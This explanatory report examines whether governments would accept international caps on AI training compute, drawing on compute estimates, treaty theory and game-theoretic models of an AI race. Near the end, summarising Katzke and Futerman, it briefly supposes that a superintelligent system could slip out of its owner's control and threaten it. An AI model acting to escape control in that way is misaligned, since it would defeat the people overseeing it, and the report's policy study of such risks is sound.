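# Whether states will accept international limits on AI compute and training

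## What states would give up under an agreement on AI training

Under an international agreement on AI training, governments would limit the AI models that companies and public agencies on their territory may build. The usual proposal is to limit the computing power used to build a model. As of December 2026, no such limit is known to be in force between states. In other fields, governments have accepted limits on their own policy, fixing exchange rates, capping tariffs and scrapping whole classes of weapons because agreements required it. They have also refused many such agreements and left some they had signed. It remains unclear when governments accept such limits, and whether they would accept them on the computing power behind advanced AI.

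A state that joins an agreement on AI training gives up policy autonomy, the freedom to choose and change its own policy without the consent of another state or body. Suppose a company asks a member state's government for permission to build a new model using more computing power than the agreement allows. The government's engineers have read the plan and think it safe, the economics ministry wants the investment, the armed forces want the model, and a rival state that never signed is preparing something larger. The government still has to refuse. The agreement takes something from the state in this case only because the government would otherwise have said yes.

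### Why the limits fall on computing power

Developers build an AI model in a training run, in which computers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) so that it predicts its data better. For a language model, the task is mostly to predict the next word. Running the finished model for its users is called inference. Both training and inference need computing power, called compute, which specialised chips supply.

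The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals, according to Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. A run's total FLOP is estimated by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 2×10^15 low-precision operations a second and running at 40% of that speed for three months, perform about 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

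A government that wanted to slow AI development could in principle try to limit data, algorithms or the hiring of researchers, but algorithms can be emailed and researchers can move. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that few firms can make. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by a nonprofit research institute, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines used to print the chips. An H100 chip cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, and a frontier project (one at the leading edge of the field) needs tens to hundreds of thousands of such chips. The data centers that house them are hard to miss. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates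 that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion, need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields.

This makes chips easier to control than ideas, though still not easy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Such a wide range suggests that chip counts would be an unreliable basis for an agreement.

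Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A ceiling set between the two would have blocked the older model and allowed the newer one. The comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute in total when earlier experiments are included.

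### The size of recent training runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, updated 5 November). Developers rarely publish figures for individual models, so outsiders estimate them. In an undated summary, Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives a later estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that is about twice as high.

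| Model | Year | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2.3×10^21 | Construction Physics |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10^25 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4×10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | 4.6×10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5×10^26 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10^27 | Internazionale |

Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives rough figures for Astra's training, with 100,000 processors running for 90 to 120 days at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects the next model to need 400,000 processors.

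Outside estimates of training compute are imprecise. When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch AI infers a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When the institute tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In mid-2025 it listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers, and 22 more that it could not rule out. An outsider therefore can't tell a training run just below a limit from one at twice the limit, so someone would need inside access to check whether a developer had complied.

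A government that accepts a fixed ceiling on training compute is also agreeing to forbid something that gets cheaper every year and that more and more companies will be able to afford. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which means that the price of a given training run falls by about a third a year. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 the world's largest data centre could have repeated the training of GPT-4, a frontier model in 2023, more than 20 times a month.

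### The four things a state can yield

People who say that an agreement takes away a state's sovereignty may mean that the state has given up any of four things: its choice of policy, the right to change that policy, the power to judge its own compliance, or its secrecy. A state can give up one of these and keep the others.

How much a government would give up depends on where the agreement sets the ceiling on training compute. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have ruled out 33 models by mid-2025. A ceiling of 10^28 FLOP would not have ruled out any training run known by late 2026, though if the recent trend continues, it would start to constrain training in about a year and a half. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, observes that some agreements require deep changes of policy while others ratify what states were already doing, and that this is separate from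 whether an agreement is legally binding. One of his examples is the 2002 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, which was fully binding but, by the White House's own description, codified reductions that the two presidents had already announced.

The right to change the policy depends partly on legal form. A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a pledge does not. Raustiala's examples of pledges include the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and human rights in Europe, and the Basel Accord of 1988, on the capital that banks must hold. The committee behind the Basel Accord states that its conclusions were never meant to have legal force. In the case of the company that wants to train a model, a government under a pledge could approve the run and face anger abroad. A government under a binding agreement would also be breaking the law, unless it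 had first withdrawn under the agreement's terms. This would be true even if no court could hear the case. Raustiala points out that lawyers still regard many rules of constitutional law as law, although judges are unlikely to enforce them. He treats bindingness as a yes-or-no property, whereas depth and monitoring come in degrees. Whether an agreement is binding is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much a state has conceded, since a strict pledge with inspectors could constrain a state more than a binding treaty with a high ceiling and no inspectors.

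States would also give up the power to judge compliance if they let an international body decide whether a company's training run stayed below the ceiling. This would be delegation, which *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines as two or more states authorising an international body to decide or act. A promise by itself does not qualify. In the UN convention on migrant workers, for instance, the first 71 articles contain commitments, and states delegate authority only in the later articles, which set up a committee. The annual G7 summits involve almost no delegation, because the leaders have given the group no authority in advance. The body's decisions need not be binding, but a committee that may only advise holds less delegated authority than one that can bind states.

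Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight types of authority that states can grant. An international body may legislate, adjudicate disputes, issue regulations, monitor and enforce compliance, set agendas, do research and give advice, carry out policies, or pass its tasks to someone else (redelegation). Under an AI agreement, a panel of scientists that reports on the risks of large models would only have the authority to research and advise. A team that visits data centres would have monitoring authority, a tribunal that rules on disputed training runs would have adjudicative authority, and a council that could vote to lower the compute limit would have something close to legislative authority. A government might welcome the panel but find the council intolerable, so whether states will accept delegation has to be assessed separately for each type of authority.

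The body can also consist of the states themselves. Scholars often call this pooling and distinguish it from delegation, but Bradley and Kelley count it as delegation because a state can be outvoted. The conference of member states in the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The UN Security Council can bind UN members over their objection unless they hold a veto. An AI council modelled on the Security Council, with vetoes for the United States and China, would require those two governments to give up much less control than other states.

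States would give up some secrecy by letting others see what their computers are doing. This often accompanies delegation to an international body, but either can happen alone. Two rivals could inspect each other directly, or a body could judge compliance from public information. States have already lost some of this secrecy, since Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits. Satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one, and much of what an inspector would find has nothing to do with frontier training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together accounted for roughly 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta for perhaps another 15%. The rest did other work, such as recommending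 videos or serving cloud customers, who also have confidential information to protect.

Hathaway (2007), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argues that critics of international law overstate how much sovereignty states lose. On her account, an agreement without delegation takes away little or no sovereignty. Delegation takes away less than it seems to, because the state consented to it and because it can secure ends that no state could reach alone. This last point applies well to AI, since a government that fears a rival's training run can't forbid it by domestic law, and may have to refuse such runs itself to get the rival to do the same. Her claim about agreements without delegation fits AI poorly. A promise to refuse large training runs, even with no inspectors or tribunal, would leave a government's formal authority intact but take away a policy that it may care about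 more than almost any other. Hathaway discusses a wider definition of sovereignty costs, from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, that counts mere differences in outcome. She finds it too broad, and she is probably right for most treaties, but for a cap on AI training it seems closer to what ministers would be arguing about.

### What a limit on training would touch

States would first give up some freedom in industrial policy, and the stakes are uneven. American companies control about 80% of the computing power that drives AI, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report from Epoch AI's figures, and Google alone is thought to have four times as many AI chips as all Chinese companies combined. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Under a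 single ceiling for all states, the United States would therefore leave expensive capacity partly unused for its main purpose, while China would give up the chance to catch up by building more. The scale of investment is another reason states might refuse. The same source puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

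Armed forces can use the same chips as companies, and often the same models. If the agreement covers military training runs, states have to let inspectors into defence sites, but if it exempts them, any government can move a forbidden run into a defence ministry.

How much research a state would give up depends on what the agreement counts. A ceiling on single training runs would leave experiments unrestricted, and developers spend heavily on those. A company at the ceiling could use its spare chips to find better methods, then train a stronger model in a run of the permitted size. To close that gap, the agreement would have to limit experiments or total compute, which would also restrict work that few people would describe as building a dangerous model.

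Governments already regulate the chip trade, but so far each has kept the right to change its rules. The United States has used that right repeatedly. According to Epoch AI, it tightened its export rules in 2023, extended them to another Nvidia chip in April 2025 and partly loosened them later that year. An agreement that fixed who may buy which chips would end that freedom. It would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies control the bottlenecks in the supply chain.

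### What the evidence can show

Nobody can observe how states behave under a cap on AI training, so the evidence is mostly indirect, and each kind has limits. Theories of international cooperation give reasons why a government might bind itself, without showing how often those reasons prevail. Formal models of an AI race make the logic exact, but their results depend on assumptions about payoffs and information that no one has been able to measure. The histories of monetary, trade and arms agreements show governments giving up real powers and sometimes taking them back. However, a currency or a missile resembles a training run only in some respects, so each comparison has to be justified. Statistical studies cover many treaties at once, but because states choose which treaties to join, a researcher can easily credit a treaty with behaviour that its members would have shown anyway (a selection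 effect). Experiments and surveys record what people say they would accept, usually with nothing at stake. The diplomatic record on AI is the most direct evidence, but it is short, and a government's signature on a pledge is weak evidence of what it would do under a binding cap. Engineers can test whether inspectors could detect a forbidden run, but not whether any government would let them in. Draft agreements are useful for checking whether the provisions fit together on paper, but they provide very little evidence about who would sign.

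## Theories of why governments bind themselves

Scholars have offered several main reasons why a government would give up some of its policy autonomy. It may want other states to hold back, which they will do only if it does too. It may distrust its own future decisions, or those of the politicians who will replace it. A stronger state may have threatened or paid it. It may also want other states to believe its promises. Several of these reasons can apply at once, but they lead to different expectations about which governments sign, on what terms, and when they leave.

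### Mutual gain from restraint

In the 1980s Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, and several colleagues argued that rival states can restrain each other without a world government. They started from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Suppose two states agree to keep their tariffs low. Each gets 3 points if both keep the agreement and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a state gains by cheating whether it expects its partner to comply (5 points instead of 3) or to cheat (1 instead of 0). Both therefore cheat, and each gets 1 point instead of 3.

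States usually deal with each other repeatedly, so they can retaliate against cheating. In a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger, each state complies until the other cheats, then never complies again. Whether this threat works depends on how much a government cares about later rounds. The discount factor, d, measures this from 0 to 1. Compared with the same payoff today, a payoff one round away is worth d times as much, a payoff two rounds away is worth d² times as much, and so on.

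Complying forever is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) shows that complying is worth at least as much as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d, or d ≥ 0.5.

That calculation assumes that the other state notices at once. If the cheating goes unseen for three rounds, the cheater collects 5 three times before its payoff drops to 1, and the total is 5 + 5d + 5d² + d³/(1 − d). Multiplying by (1 − d) again gives 5 − 4d³, so complying is now at least as good as cheating only if d³ ≥ 0.5, which means d must be at least about 0.79. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the agreement if cheating were noticed at once but break it if detection took three rounds, even though the payoffs in each round are the same. With a lag of ten rounds, the factor would have to be at least 0.93. Inspectors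 who detect cheating quickly can therefore make an agreement hold even if they cannot punish anyone.

A more damaging breakdown also lowers the required discount factor. With immediate detection, that factor is the gain from cheating once, 5 − 3, divided by the difference between the payoffs from cheating and from having no deal, 5 − 1. If a breakdown left both states with −3 instead of 1, the required factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

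If this explanation is right, new agreements should appear when monitoring improves, when governments become more patient, or when a new joint benefit arises. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of satellites, which let rivals verify arms treaties they previously could not. International organisations should also help, because they regularly bring governments together and give them information about each other.

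The main objection comes from realists, scholars who think states care above all about power and security. They argue that a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would grow stronger and later use that strength against it. Fearon accepts that this could happen, but finds little evidence of it in the trade disputes realists studied. Officials in those disputes wanted a better deal for their own industries and did not seem to fear later threats from their partners. Since these disputes were mostly between allies, the objection could still hold for military rivals.

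### Bargaining over the terms

Fearon criticizes the repeated game for containing only one way to cooperate. Negotiators can write a real treaty in many ways, and states disagree about which version they want, so they have to settle the terms before they can enforce anything. He models the negotiation as a war of attrition over two possible deals. Each state prefers a different one, and both go without an agreement until one gives in.

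In this model, a patient government is less tempted to cheat, because it values the later rounds that cheating would spoil. But it is also more willing to hold out for better terms, because it expects to live under them for a long time and loses little by waiting. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the equilibrium with the longest delays, the expected wait for agreement is one year, and the states agree within a year about 63% of the time. At a 1% discount rate, his formula gives an expected wait of ten years.

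In the model, a state's bargaining strength also depends on how much it loses without an agreement. When neither side knows how much the other is losing, the state that loses less holds out longer and tends to get its preferred terms. A state that would suffer more without a deal will accept a lopsided one. Between equally strong states, lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, since the disadvantaged side has less to lose by cheating.

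Much of this depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If negotiators can compromise between the two and each knows the least the other will accept, standard models predict that they will agree immediately. If they can compromise but don't know the least the other will accept, they could in theory agree quickly or after a long delay. It is therefore safer to conclude only that patience can cause deadlock.

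Fearon also points out a bias in the historical record. Governments have little reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they think no one could enforce, so historians can mostly study only negotiations in which enforcement looked manageable. If negotiators in these cases seldom worried about cheating, the reason may just be that governments avoided subjects where cheating was a serious worry.

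### Agreements among many states

Cooperation is harder when many states share a benefit and none can be excluded from it, because a state can stay outside the agreement and still gain from its members' efforts. Economists call this free-riding. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines self-enforcing treaties, which each party keeps because of what would follow if it did not. The paper concludes that when many countries share a resource, such treaties can do little to improve on what countries would do without one.

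FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of his model in which ten identical countries can cut pollution. Each country benefits from the total cut but pays only for its own, and that cost rises with the square of the cut. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself. The units of benefit are arbitrary.

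| Members | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When two countries have signed, a third gets 4,600 whether or not it joins, so it may as well join. When three have signed, joining would reduce an outsider's benefit from 6,200 to 5,600, so the treaty stops growing at three members and achieves about 12% of the possible gain. If all ten countries signed, any one of them could raise its benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

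The number three depends on the costs and benefits in this example. Under other assumptions, a stable agreement can have anywhere from no members to every country. But when many countries share the problem, nearly all of them sign only if full cooperation would achieve little more than they would achieve acting separately.

Under a grim trigger, all the other members abandon a treaty forever if one country cheats. In FAO's version of the repeated game, this threat can sustain full cooperation among any number of countries if the discount factor is at least 0.5. But once a country had cheated, the others would all prefer renegotiating to losing a useful treaty, and a potential cheater would know this. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore counts a punishment as credible only if the countries imposing it would still want to do so as a group. On this stricter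 test, self-enforcing treaties can sustain full cooperation among some 200 countries only if the total gains from it are small, and for some problems they cannot sustain it among even three.

In Barrett's main case, it would make no difference if governments always kept the treaties they signed, because a state that would have cheated can decline to join instead. International law doesn't oblige it to sign, so a good record of compliance among members doesn't show that a treaty has dealt with free-riding.

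### Penalties on outsiders

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, agrees that voluntary coalitions tend to be "either small or shallow", but argues that a club could be both large and demanding if it penalised outsiders. Members of his proposed club would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. Countries that abandon a treaty to punish a cheater also hurt themselves, but in the trade models he uses, a small tariff benefits the countries that charge it, so they have no reason to waive it.

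He tested the idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. In one example, the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year. With a 4% tariff on outsiders, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

In all his simulations, no region joined when the tariff was zero. At carbon prices of up to $25, a 3% tariff was enough to capture all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50, a 5% tariff captured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, because cutting emissions cost them more than the penalty did. A fixed penalty can therefore support stricter agreements only up to a point.

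These results depend on the assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Tariffs on the countries still outside the club account for $36.7 billion of the American gain from joining. Without that income the gain would shrink to $7.4 billion, and retaliatory tariffs could wipe it out. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to forbid retaliation, but the states that expect to be penalised would have to consent. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

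Some evidence from treaties supports Nordhaus. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer restricts trade with non-members, and nearly every country has joined it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such restrictions, and Nordhaus calls it a failure. But the two treaties also required countries to give up different things, so comparing them can't show how much the trade restrictions achieved by themselves.

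### Pressure and payment by stronger states

In Nordhaus's club, all members penalise outsiders under the same rule. Many realists think agreements more often result from pressure by a few powerful governments, which threaten weaker ones or pay them to accept. Fearon mentions the trade disputes of the 1990s, in which the United States threatened tariffs unless its partners offered better terms. An example of payment is the Convention on Biological Diversity, which commits rich countries to cover the agreed extra costs that poorer ones incur by conserving species.

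If states bind themselves mainly because of pressure or payment, the terms should favour the states that can most easily do without an agreement, and weak states should lose interest when the threats or the money stop. Pressure and payment explain less well why powerful states accept limits on themselves. Powerful states might do so to make a deal acceptable to others, but then they are at least partly seeking mutual gain.

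Payments also create a new free-rider problem. Every rich country benefits when a poorer one protects its forests, whoever pays, so each would like the others to pay. The FAO paper applies Barrett's model to the donors and again finds that many countries can cooperate fully only when doing so would achieve little.

Nordhaus adds that arguments over money can break up a coalition. Suppose three states decide by majority how to share a gain of 300, and first agree on 100 each. Two of them can then vote themselves 110 each and leave 80 for the third, which could respond by offering one of them a better split. A new majority can overturn any division, so he leaves side payments out of his club.

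### Tying one's own hands

Governments sometimes accept outside limits because people at home would not otherwise believe their promises. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out later. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, illustrates this with monetary policy. A government promises low inflation, but once firms and workers have agreed wages on that basis, it can raise employment before an election by letting prices rise faster. Firms and workers foresee this and set higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. The government would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise.

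Francesco Giavazzi and Marco Pagano applied this reasoning to exchange rates in 1988. They argued that a government with a record of high inflation could gain credibility by joining the European Monetary System, which tied its currency to the German mark. If the government then let prices rise faster than Germany's, its exporters would lose customers abroad, so the public would have more reason to believe it would keep inflation down.

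Governments whose promises are little trusted at home should therefore be the most eager to accept outside commitments, and investors should trust them more afterwards. Ginsburg's *International Delegation and State Disaggregation* cites a 2005 study by Stefan Voigt, which found that countries belonging to more international organisations had better risk ratings. This is consistent with the prediction about investors, although well-run countries may simply join more organisations.

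One objection is that a government could bind itself at home instead, for example by making its central bank independent. Ginsburg replies that a party that stays in power long enough can influence who runs the central bank and who sits on the courts, whereas few states can control an international body. But domestic agencies acquire interest groups that fight to keep them, while a treaty may depend on other governments choosing to punish a violation. An international commitment binds a government only if breaking it would have serious consequences.

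### Locking in policy against successors

Moravcsik, an American political scientist, asked why governments would create international human rights courts that judge how they treat their own citizens. He argued that politicians in a new democracy fear what could follow if democracy failed, so they use an outside court to make repression harder for a later government. Leaders of an old, stable democracy have less to fear from their successors, so the court would reduce their autonomy while giving them little protection.

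Moravcsik's theory therefore predicts that new democracies will be the strongest supporters of compulsory human rights courts. Realists would expect powerful, established democracies to take the lead and press the courts on others. Moravcsik compared these predictions with the negotiating positions and confidential discussions behind the European Convention on Human Rights, and found that they supported his own. This is good evidence in the case of the convention, because the rival theories predicted different leaders, but it is a single case. Ginsburg and his colleagues found a similar pattern in national constitutions, where new democracies were more willing than old ones or autocracies to incorporate international law.

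But a successor can usually leave. Ginsburg notes that several Caribbean states left the jurisdiction of the Privy Council, a court in London, after its decisions on the death penalty. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after the court ruled against it in a case brought by Nicaragua. Leaving is harder when an agreement covers many subjects, as the World Trade Organization's does, because a government can't drop only the part it dislikes. A later government can still leave if it's willing to accept the consequences.

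### Reputation and weak commitments

A government may also keep an inconvenient promise because breaking it would make its future promises less believable. *The Design of International Agreements* (Guzman, 2003) uses this idea to explain why states often choose weak agreements. States frequently do without a binding treaty, a court for disputes or a system of monitoring, even though these would make their promises more credible by making violations more damaging to the violator.

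Guzman's explanation starts from a difference between treaties and private contracts. A company that breaks a contract usually pays the other company damages, whereas a state that breaks an agreement loses reputation, and the injured state gains little or nothing. Both governments know when they sign that either might become the violator, and a stricter agreement would increase the loss from a violation.

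Suppose, using invented figures, that a court would reduce the chance of a violation from 20% to 10% but raise the reputational loss from each violation from 10 to 50. The expected reputational loss would rise from 2 to 5. The court would be worthwhile only if the violations it prevented saved the two states more than 3 in total, so each violation would have to do more than 30 in joint damage. States should therefore include courts and inspectors when a breach would be very harmful and they would do much to prevent it, and leave them out when the likely harm is modest.

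It is hard to say how much a damaged reputation harms a state that breaks an agreement. Ginsburg points out that other governments decide whether to punish a violator according to their own politics at the time and the violator's power. Reputation may also belong partly to the leader rather than the state. Kiesow Cortez cites a 2009 study by Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues, which found that a change of leader made alliances more likely to end early, but only in non-democracies.

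### Escape clauses

Governments know that the temptation to cheat can rise suddenly, for instance when imports threaten a politically important industry, but the theories so far treat it as constant. An escape clause lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation under stated conditions. In 2001 Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued that such clauses can help governments reach and keep trade agreements, provided that using the clause carries a penalty.

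Suppose the gain from cheating in the tariff game is normally 5 but rises to 9 in an occasional bad year, and that bad years are rare enough to ignore when valuing the future. By the earlier formula, compliance in a bad year requires a discount factor of at least (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. A government with a discount factor of 0.6 would keep the agreement in normal years but break it in the first bad one. Cooperation would then end permanently.

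Now suppose the agreement lets a government suspend its obligation for one round if it accepts a penalty of 2.5, after which both sides go back to complying. In a normal year, suspending would bring 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from complying, so the government has no reason to use the clause. In a bad year, suspending brings 9 − 2.5 = 6.5. This is 2.5 less than open cheating would bring, but it preserves future cooperation, which is worth 3 at this discount factor. Any penalty between 2 and 3 would have the same effect. A smaller one would lead the government to suspend in normal years too, and a larger one would lead it to break the agreement in bad years.

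An escape clause can make a deeper commitment acceptable, because without one the two states might have to settle for smaller tariff cuts so that neither would be tempted to cheat even in a bad year. Rosendorff and Milner's argument implies that escape clauses should be most common where governments are most uncertain about future pressure at home. But negotiators have to decide what a government must give up to use the clause before they know how bad a bad year will be, and a government that wants to give up less has a strong incentive to exaggerate its troubles.

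## Formal models of a race between states to build advanced AI

In the repeated tariff game, a state that cheats risks only its partner's retaliation, whereas racing to build advanced AI could be dangerous in itself. A government that thinks a rushed project might end in catastrophe for everyone, including the winner, may prefer to hold back even if nobody would punish it for racing. Since 2024, several researchers have built models to work out how great the danger would have to be for states to hold back. Some models concern superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and others advanced AI more broadly.

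### Perceived danger and the temptation to race

In a simple example with invented payoffs, two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 4. A state that races alone gets 6, but a catastrophe would subtract 20 from its payoff. If its government puts the chance of catastrophe at p, racing alone is worth 6 − 20p on average, which is less than 4 once p exceeds 10%. At 5%, racing alone is worth 5, so the government is tempted to race. At 15%, it is worth 3, so the government would rather hold back, provided its rival does too.

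If the rival races, much of the danger exists whatever the state does. Suppose that, before counting the danger, a state gets −3 if it holds back while its rival races, and 1 if both race. Suppose also that one racer creates a 15% chance of catastrophe and a second raises it to 20%. The state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | −3 − 3 = −6 |
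| State races | 6 − 3 = 3 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

Each state now does best by matching the other, holding back if the other holds back and racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and a race are both equilibria, meaning that neither state would change its choice alone. An agreement may therefore only need to reassure each government that the other is holding back, whereas in a one-round prisoner's dilemma it has to include a threat of punishment.

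With these figures, a government whose rival is already racing would hold back only if joining the race added more than 20 percentage points to the risk, however high the risk from the rival alone.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) calculates when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

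In one model, two states each choose to race or to pause. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W = 1. A catastrophe harms each state by an amount C. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, so a "pause" is closer to slow, fully safe development than to a ban. Two equally capable states that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning. In the main case, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to about 82%.

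The model's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable states when the winner takes everything. If its rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too when C is at least about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If its rival races, the state pauses only when C is at least about 8.9, because pausing alone would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18% but lower the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. The risk would fall so little because the rival would probably win anyway.

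Both thresholds fall if winning matters less, or if states are less sure what it takes to build superintelligence. The formulas give these values for equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Technological uncertainty | C needed to pause beside a pausing rival | C needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

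Below the lower threshold both states race, and above the higher one both pause. Between the two they are in a trust dilemma.

When one state is well ahead, another possible outcome is that the leader pauses while the other state races. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both make the same choice, this happens for values of C between about 1.0 and 3.7. The laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 10% to about 33%. If the American lead in computing power is as large as it appears, China might therefore be harder to persuade than the United States, at least in this model.

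Roussel and colleagues believe governments see the potential cost as rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety summits that began in 2023. These are signs of concern, but they don't show that any government puts C above 1.6 or any other number.

### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, but argues that they count against racing. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A decisive advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival that saw such a project coming would have reason to attack the project's data centres before it was finished.

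Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if no one attacked. First, a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew very fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. Second, even a controlled system would give a few people so much power at home that American democracy might not survive. They conclude that an informed government would race only if it expected others to, so the problem is again one of trust.

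Their argument doesn't apply to a government that wants a steady economic lead in AI and has no plan for military dominance. They also expect that inspectors could easily distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That looks doubtful, because the largest known training runs are commercial and use the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar result by revising a payoff table step by step. They define AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. In the table, rival powers, typically the United States and China, each choose whether to race. The table starts as a prisoner's dilemma, which is how they think supporters of racing see the situation.

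| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One races alone | Both race | One holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than supporters admit | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the danger | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes, and the first revision leaves that ranking unchanged. The extra danger is subtracted only when both states race, although a lone racer could also lose control of its system. The game changes when racing alone is given a lower value, because of doubt that a small lead would let one state dominate another, and when mutual restraint is given a higher value. Readers who think a small lead would be decisive, or who expect little from cooperation, have less reason to accept the final table.

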